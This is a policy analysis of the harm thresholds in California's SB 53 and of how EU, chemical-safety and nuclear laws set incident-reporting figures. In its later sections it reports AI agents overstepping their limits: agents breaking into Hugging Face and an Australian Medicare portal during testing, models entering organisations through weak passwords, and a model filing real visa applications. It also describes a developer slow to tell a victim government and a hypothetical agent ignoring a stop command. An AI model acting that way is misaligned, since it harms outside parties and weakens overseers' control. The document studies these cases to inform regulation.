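Whether the Tokyo attack meets the threshold depends on how a court counts casualties. The attack killed 14 people, the last of whom died in 2020, and a common tally of severe injuries is 50. Neither number exceeds 50, so the attack qualifies only if a court adds them together or reads "serious" broadly. If "serious" includes moderate cases, the attack easily qualifies, since one Tokyo hospital that received 640 victims graded five as severe and another 107 as moderate. The attackers struck several trains within minutes under one plan, so the attack should count as a single incident.

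The anthrax letters seem like the kind of event the weapons clause is meant to cover, but by the US Justice Department's count they killed or sickened only 22 people. They might still meet the damage threshold, since some wider estimates of their total cost exceed $1 billion. But the sender posted the letters in two batches about three weeks apart, so a developer could argue that these were two incidents.

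A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya, which the American government attributed to Russian military intelligence, at roughly ten times the $1 billion threshold. Much of that was lost business, which may not count. American prosecutors named only three victims in their indictment and put those victims' combined losses at nearly $1 billion, just short of the threshold.

WannaCry and NotPetya do not meet the condition on oversight, even though both spread from computer to computer without further human help. The clause covers the conduct of a frontier model, and a self-spreading program is not one. If a model had only written code for the officers who released it, they would still have directed its work. The attacks would meet this condition only if a model had carried them out itself with nobody meaningfully in charge.

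Criminals used ransomware to attack Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put the 2024 cost at about $3.1 billion, most of it spent on responding to the attack. The attack also exposed the data of roughly 190 million people. A hospital that received its insurance payments two months late had a serious problem, though it may not have lost any property.

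The attacks that best fit the listed behaviours were too small or only just large enough, while the most harmful ones had human operators. None of the five would clearly qualify, but a worse version might. A larger chemical attack on a crowded train, for example, is easy to foresee, and the developer's duty to assess covers foreseeable versions too.

### The dispute over present harms

Goodwin describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk rather than on more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Critics of that priority think it does harm. In March 2023, responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that talk of powerful future systems distracts from what companies already do, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic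 media. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial that June.

If they are right, a law like SB 53 takes up attention that could go to other harms. Legislators can claim to have regulated AI and companies can point to their published frameworks, but a family whose child has died finds that none of it applies to them. The act's history gives this view some support. Legislators relied on the findings of a working group with a deliberately narrow remit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explicitly leaves effects on labour, the environmental impact of data centres and the full range of ways people can misuse AI for further work.

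There is little evidence that concern about AI catastrophe displaces concern about other AI harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Opinion surveys can't show how legislators divide their time, but Wharton's *SB 53*, a business-school guide to the act, counts more than 100 AI laws in 38 states over the previous twelve months, most of them on consumer protection and bias.

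Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots passed in the same session. That day he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill could amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots altogether. His reason and the industry's opposition were unrelated to catastrophic risk, which suggests that AB 1064 would have met the same objections without SB 53.

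### What other laws reach

Defenders of a narrow definition can say that other laws deal with everyday harms. SB 53 leaves room for those laws. It overrides recent city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a broader definition would have displaced more local law.

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar protocol, but only the Attorney General can enforce it. Neither law requires a minimum number of victims.

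These laws offer limited help in the actual cases. Adam Raine died before either took effect. California's law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which arguably includes ChatGPT, while New York's covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, a poor description of a homework assistant. Mathias Habib died after both were in force, but he lived in Lebanon, and a court might hold that California's act does not protect users abroad. According to LBCI, his mother complains that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her after he raised suicide directly, but SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis service, not a warning to a parent. Bowen Wan's case concerns medication, which neither law's protocol covers.

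Product liability and negligence law are more flexible because they cover a single death of any kind and don't require a statute about AI. A federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's suit go forward in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle it in January 2026. But plaintiffs have to prove that a conversation caused a death and wait years for an answer, and a settlement can leave the legal question open.

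For other harms in the Report the cover is uneven:

- Criminal law already forbids fraud, but it punishes the scammer, whom the police often can't find.
- The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It places no duty on the developer of the tool that made them.
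- Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. Its threshold also starts at 50 people, but it can add together smaller layoffs within 90 days. It does nothing for a graduate whom nobody hires.
- No law seems to deal with lost skills or a slow shift in people's opinions, and it is hard to imagine what one would require.

These laws also apply mostly after harm has occurred, whereas SB 53's main contribution is to make companies study a danger in advance and publish a summary. SB 243 takes a small step in that direction by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But a count of referrals would not show whether the conversations left users worse off. A developer that found such an effect in its own data could keep the result private unless another rule or a court required disclosure.

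### Whether 50 people is too few

Wharton reports that industry representatives, by contrast, thought the definition too broad. The guide's summary makes that complaint look stronger than it is, because it misreads the definition in the same way as the Future of Privacy Forum. Still, 50 casualties is a low number for the word "catastrophic". One airliner crash can kill several times as many people, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of casualties. The dollar threshold is not extraordinary either. American government scientists counted 28 weather and climate disasters in 2023 that each cost the country at least $1 billion.

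The list of behaviours excludes most of the bus crashes and factory fires in which a developer's model might play a part, just as it excludes the rail collision. If the definition relied only on the casualty and damage figures, the objection would be right, and the developer would have to assess every such accident.

An ordinary accident is most likely to meet the definition through the evasion clause. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant has a software fault and keeps running after an operator tells it to stop, causing a leak that seriously injures 55 workers. On a wide reading of "evading", this could be a catastrophic harm under the act, though most people would call it an industrial accident. Treating it as a catastrophic harm would add little work for the developer, perhaps another section in its assessment and an incident report, and a regulator would probably want to know about an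 agent that ignores a stop command.

Raising the threshold could exclude the Tokyo attack, the best-known example of a private group using a chemical weapon on a city. The attack caused 64 deaths and severe injuries by the common tally, so it would have met the "more than 100" threshold in SB 53's July 2025 draft only if moderate injuries also counted. It would not have met a threshold of 1,000 on any plausible reading of serious injury.

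## Other designs: open-ended definitions, low reporting thresholds and tiers

California could have avoided the argument over whether 50 people is too few by leaving the figure out, as the European Union did. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not set a minimum number of people a model must be able to hurt before its developer has duties, and its incident-reporting rule applies from a single death. Safety laws for chemical plants and nuclear reactors do use casualty thresholds, but these are far below 50.

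### The European definitions

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on a model.

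"Significant" and "at scale" are unclear to developers, as "material" is in SB 53, and the definition has no 50-casualty minimum to reduce the uncertainty. But it covers harms that SB 53 leaves out. For example, a model that swung an election by persuading voters could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone.

The EU does use a number to decide which models to regulate. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, and the Commission can also designate models below 10^25. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, cites Epoch AI's estimate that as of May 2026 three models exceeded the American threshold and about fifteen fell between the two.

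Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must do four things:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

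Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition has no list of behaviours, so it does not matter whether a human supervised the model. If a poisoner killed 12 people with a model's help, the deaths would count in the EU but, on the natural reading, would fall outside California's reporting duty. The 80 deaths in the hypothetical rail collision would also count in the EU.

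### Four risks and four deadlines

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation (distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions).

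All four are among the eight risks in the International AI Safety Report, but SB 53's definition covers only the first three. The overlap is unsurprising because some of the same people worked on these documents. CSIS notes that Yoshua Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation and that Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of another working group, co-wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.

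Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They must define measurable risk tiers and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The EU therefore lets developers set the threshold, as California does, but crossing it has a heavier consequence.

The Code sorts serious incidents into tiers by deadline:

| What the incident involves | First report due within |
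|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. CSIS concludes that developers generally get longer in the EU than under most American bills, though the two-day deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours.

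The deadline for reporting a death is twice as long as the deadline for reporting a cyberattack, presumably because the deadlines reflect urgency rather than the severity of the harm. Officials who hear about a spreading attack within days can still warn other targets, but an early report cannot help someone who has already died.

With a threshold of one death, counting is easy but establishing causation is hard. The Code requires a report when the developer establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. Tens of thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year whatever the chatbot did, so a developer that reads "indirectly" loosely might have to send the AI Office thousands of reports, while one that reads it strictly might send none until a court has ruled. The developer makes that choice first, and the AI Office may never learn of the cases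 the developer left out.

The wording on fundamental rights creates a similar problem. The other three outcomes require a death or something "serious", but this one requires only a breach. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so on a literal reading, a single chatbot answer that unlawfully discloses someone's address could be a serious incident. The AI Office is unlikely to want a report on every such answer, but the text sets no limit, so developers have to set their own.

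### Hugging Face under the European rules

The July breach injured nobody and did limited damage, so according to Cal OES it fell below California's threshold. In *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that the EU definition arguably would not cover the breach either, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property.

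The rights category would have been the easiest to satisfy, since one customer's personal file might have been enough. But the German technology site Hardwareluxx reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the intrusion did not affect other customers' models and datasets. The Commission states in its guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could hold that the Commission had added a category the legislators left out.

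The Code is clearer because it lists cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the Code, and on July 20 it connected the attack to its own testing, so a first report would have been due by July 25. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But a developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, could still rely on the narrower definition in the Act.

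Lawyers have also objected that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and that OpenAI was running a test (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official has answered that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

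The Act's text gives the official only limited support. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data. Although the attack hit a live company, that definition describes a planned trial rather than an escape. The official may have a better argument that an attack on an outsider is no longer "testing" at all. The exemption also fits OpenAI's unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if Sol was already on sale in Europe.

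The Commission has so far used the Act to request information. Article 55 has bound developers since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, after the breach. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests to August 29. Some of them concerned security, outside evaluation and model monitoring, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name.

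In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their subjects match those of the August requests, so these may be the same letters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the inquiry at a summit in Dublin. The AI Office's scientific advisory panel, which includes Bengio, is helping with it. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

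If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. As of Hardwareluxx's report, the office had found no infringement and imposed no penalty. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learned with competitors. Still, the Commission received a notification and a basis for follow-up questions under the open definition, while California received no mandatory report on the same facts.

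### An undefined "severe risk"

Open-ended wording can also leave too much undefined. OpenAI proposed a federal law of its own in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint that it released on June 2, 2026. The law would require companies to evaluate "severe risks" before release, require a review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and replace state laws on the same subject. Two weeks later, in a line-by-line commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) objected that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on that term.

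Each of those provisions needs the definition for a different reason. An employee has to know before speaking up whether the law protects a warning about 30 possible deaths. Companies and victims need to know which harms the liability principle covers. Khan notes that the blueprint states this principle in a single sentence and leaves Congress to write a workable standard. The blueprint also overrides state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". If Congress does not define that phrase precisely, Khan expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins.

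She does not ask for a casualty figure. Congress could supply one by copying SB 53's definition, which is already in force. But SB 53 mostly uses that definition to determine what a company must assess and disclose, while the blueprint would also use it to determine who can sue. The 50-person threshold would then have a much heavier consequence, and nobody has considered whether it suits that purpose.

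Khan warns that the blueprint's "critical safety incident" could run into the same problem as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Congress required operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which incidents count. The duty does not bind anyone until CISA's final rule takes effect.

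CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and moved its target to May 2026. When Khan wrote in June, more than four years after the law passed, a reportable incident still had no settled definition, so the government had gone years without the reports that Congress had voted to require.

The delay for AI would probably be shorter than this comparison suggests. CISA's proposal covered about 316,000 organisations in many industries, each with its own reasons to object, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An agency could consult all five in a month, although each would have more influence over the result.

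### Numbers in older safety laws

The EU has required reports of chemical accidents for decades, and its rules combine an open definition with low figures. The current law is the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. A plant's operator must tell the national authorities about any "major accident", meaning a major emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. This definition has no casualty threshold, and an accident can meet it without harming anyone.

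Figures enter at the next step, when the national government has to decide whether to notify the Commission. Annex VI requires notification if a dangerous substance is involved and the accident has any of these effects, among others:

- one death
- six people injured on the site who spend at least 24 hours in hospital, or one such person outside it
- damage of at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it
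- evacuation or confinement for more than two hours that adds up to at least 500 person-hours, such as 100 people kept out of their homes for five hours
- loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours that adds up to at least 1,000 person-hours

Governments should also notify accidents and near misses below these figures if they are of particular technical interest for preventing major accidents.

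Person-hour figures like Seveso's could solve SB 53's problem with business interruption. Putting a price on a hospital closure is hard, even if lost income counts toward the threshold. Under a rule like Seveso's, officials would instead multiply the number of people without a service by the number of hours they went without it.

American nuclear law uses figures for a different purpose, to help determine when operators lose certain defences in court. The Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents and provides a fund for victims, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Operators can then no longer argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was at fault, and they cannot rely on a time limit if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

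The NRC's long-standing criteria require both a substantial release and substantial damage. A release is substantial if, for instance, someone outside the plant could have received a whole-body dose above 20 rem. Five deaths or hospitalisations outside the plant within 30 days would count as substantial damage, as would $5 million of damage in total.

The casualty and dollar thresholds are low, but the radiation threshold is high. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, the highest dose anyone at the site boundary could have received was under 0.1 rem, about 1/200 of the threshold. The NRC decided in 1980 that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Insurers still paid claims, because that designation affects only the operator's defences. Separate rules require operators to report far smaller events to the NRC within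 hours, including any in which a contaminated person has to go to hospital.

### Matching the number to the consequence

| Law | People | Money | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 1 death | No figure | A report within 10 days |
| Seveso III | 1 death, or 6 in hospital | €2 million on site, €500,000 outside | The government notifies the Commission |
| Price-Anderson | 5 dead or in hospital, plus a large release | $5 million, plus a large release | The operator loses defences in court |
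| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Assessments, disclosure, reports |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | 100 | $1 billion | Immunity for the developer |

Thresholds tend to rise with the severity of the legal consequence, for good reason. Suppose a report costs a company $50,000 of staff time and might help prevent a $1 billion disaster. Requiring the report is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing the disaster. If a ban on releasing a model costs $500 million, it must have more than a one in two chance of preventing the same disaster. A legislature can therefore tolerate far more unnecessary reports than unnecessary bans, and a high threshold is one way to limit the bans.

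SB 53 fits this pattern badly. Its threshold is close to the one New York attached to a ban, but it mostly triggers paperwork. SB 1047 had a lower dollar threshold than SB 53, yet it could have stopped a release.

Price-Anderson departs from the pattern by setting a low threshold, so an operator can lose its main defences after five casualties. The low threshold makes sense because crossing it helps victims. A person with radiation sickness needs compensation just as much when four others are ill as when a hundred are. SB 3444 gets this backwards by taking compensation away once enough people have been hurt.

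SB 53 also uses the same casualty threshold for duties that place very different burdens on companies. A threshold of 50 may suit published risk assessments, which take real work and could otherwise fill up with trivial scenarios. It is too high for whistleblower protection, because protecting an employee who warns about 30 possible deaths places almost no burden on the company.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

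SB 53 does not require developers to report a loss of control that hurts nobody, and a lawsuit has since shown how much that can miss. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had been investigating the Hugging Face attack, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. The law did not make these incidents reportable, so the state learned the number by investigating. The article mentions no claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

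Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. They want reporting to depend on how much the government would learn from an event. Events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safeguards would qualify. For more burdensome disclosures, they would keep narrow categories like those in today's laws. Because the useful categories will change, they propose giving an agency a narrow power to revise them by regulation.

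They also suggest ways to reduce the reporting burden. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, send a simple notice first and the details after the emergency, and submit some information in anonymised or aggregated form. Companies should also have to meet minimum requirements for their risk assessments, since otherwise they can avoid reporting a problem by not looking for it.

The rulemaking power carries the risk Khan describes, that companies may have no duty for years if legislators leave the whole definition to an agency. California could avoid that by putting a short list in the statute, such as loss of control and unauthorised access to someone else's systems, and letting Cal OES add or remove items. The duty would then begin on a fixed date even if the agency fell behind.

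OpenAI asked for a narrower change in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. The wording has no casualty or dollar figure, which is an improvement for this purpose, and "could" covers failed attempts. But the passage Engadget quotes would only require monitoring and doesn't mention telling the state. The behaviour must also meet both conditions, so an agent that wiped a company's servers without reading anything might not count.

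Recent incidents show how differently these proposals would work:

| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's August wording | Arnold and Llerena's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations through weak passwords or open access points | Probably not | Arguable where there was no control to bypass | Yes |
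| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site | Probably not | Probably not | Probably, as unexpected conduct |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Probably not | Depends on what it could reach | Yes |

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa case. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one and submitted it. The State Department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. A rule that covers such cases will produce many reports about harmless events, which is the main drawback of Arnold and Llerena's approach.

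Reporting an incident to Sacramento would not ensure that the victim is told promptly, which was the problem in the Australian case. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then sent an email to a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Neither OpenAI's August wording nor a shorter Californian deadline would oblige a developer to warn the victim, though Arnold and Llerena would let the government pass information to companies at risk.

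GovAI goes further than either proposal, recommending mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make plans to fix what went wrong, and a trial "safe harbor" would encourage early, candid reports. Investigations take much more work than notices. METR's findings on Hugging Face came out five weeks after OpenAI's announcement and covered only 18 days of activity, so examining 80 events that thoroughly would take several teams. This is a good argument for tiers, in which every loss of control requires a short notice and officials choose a few for investigation.

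The Carnegie Endowment's November report focuses on making the existing law work. Ziosi and the other contributors describe SB 53 as a critical first step that should not be the last, and they list how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape the law for years. In their summary, they ask California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, but they do not propose a new figure. One of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES, which would do the triage.

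On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency had written with four outside experts. The recommendations would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The wider scope matters more because a shorter deadline alone would not have produced a report on Hugging Face.

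The same recommendations would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. A shutdown would be the most severe consequence in any of these designs, and the trigger as described has no numerical threshold. An official cannot wait for a casualty forecast while a model is spreading from server to server. The proposal limits the power in other ways. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order when the danger passed, and developers could challenge it in court.

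As of early December 2026, no one appears to have introduced a bill to amend SB 53's definition or reporting duty. California's legislators could propose new bills from December 7. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Neither appears to change the figures. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Scott Wiener has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

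None of the several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require incident reports had become law by late November, according to Tam in *United States*. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process, Hoefer reports. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. These efforts could still affect California, because Cal OES may accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, and a guidance document is enough under the text of SB 53 that CounselStack reproduces. A fairly modest federal standard could qualify because California's is so low.
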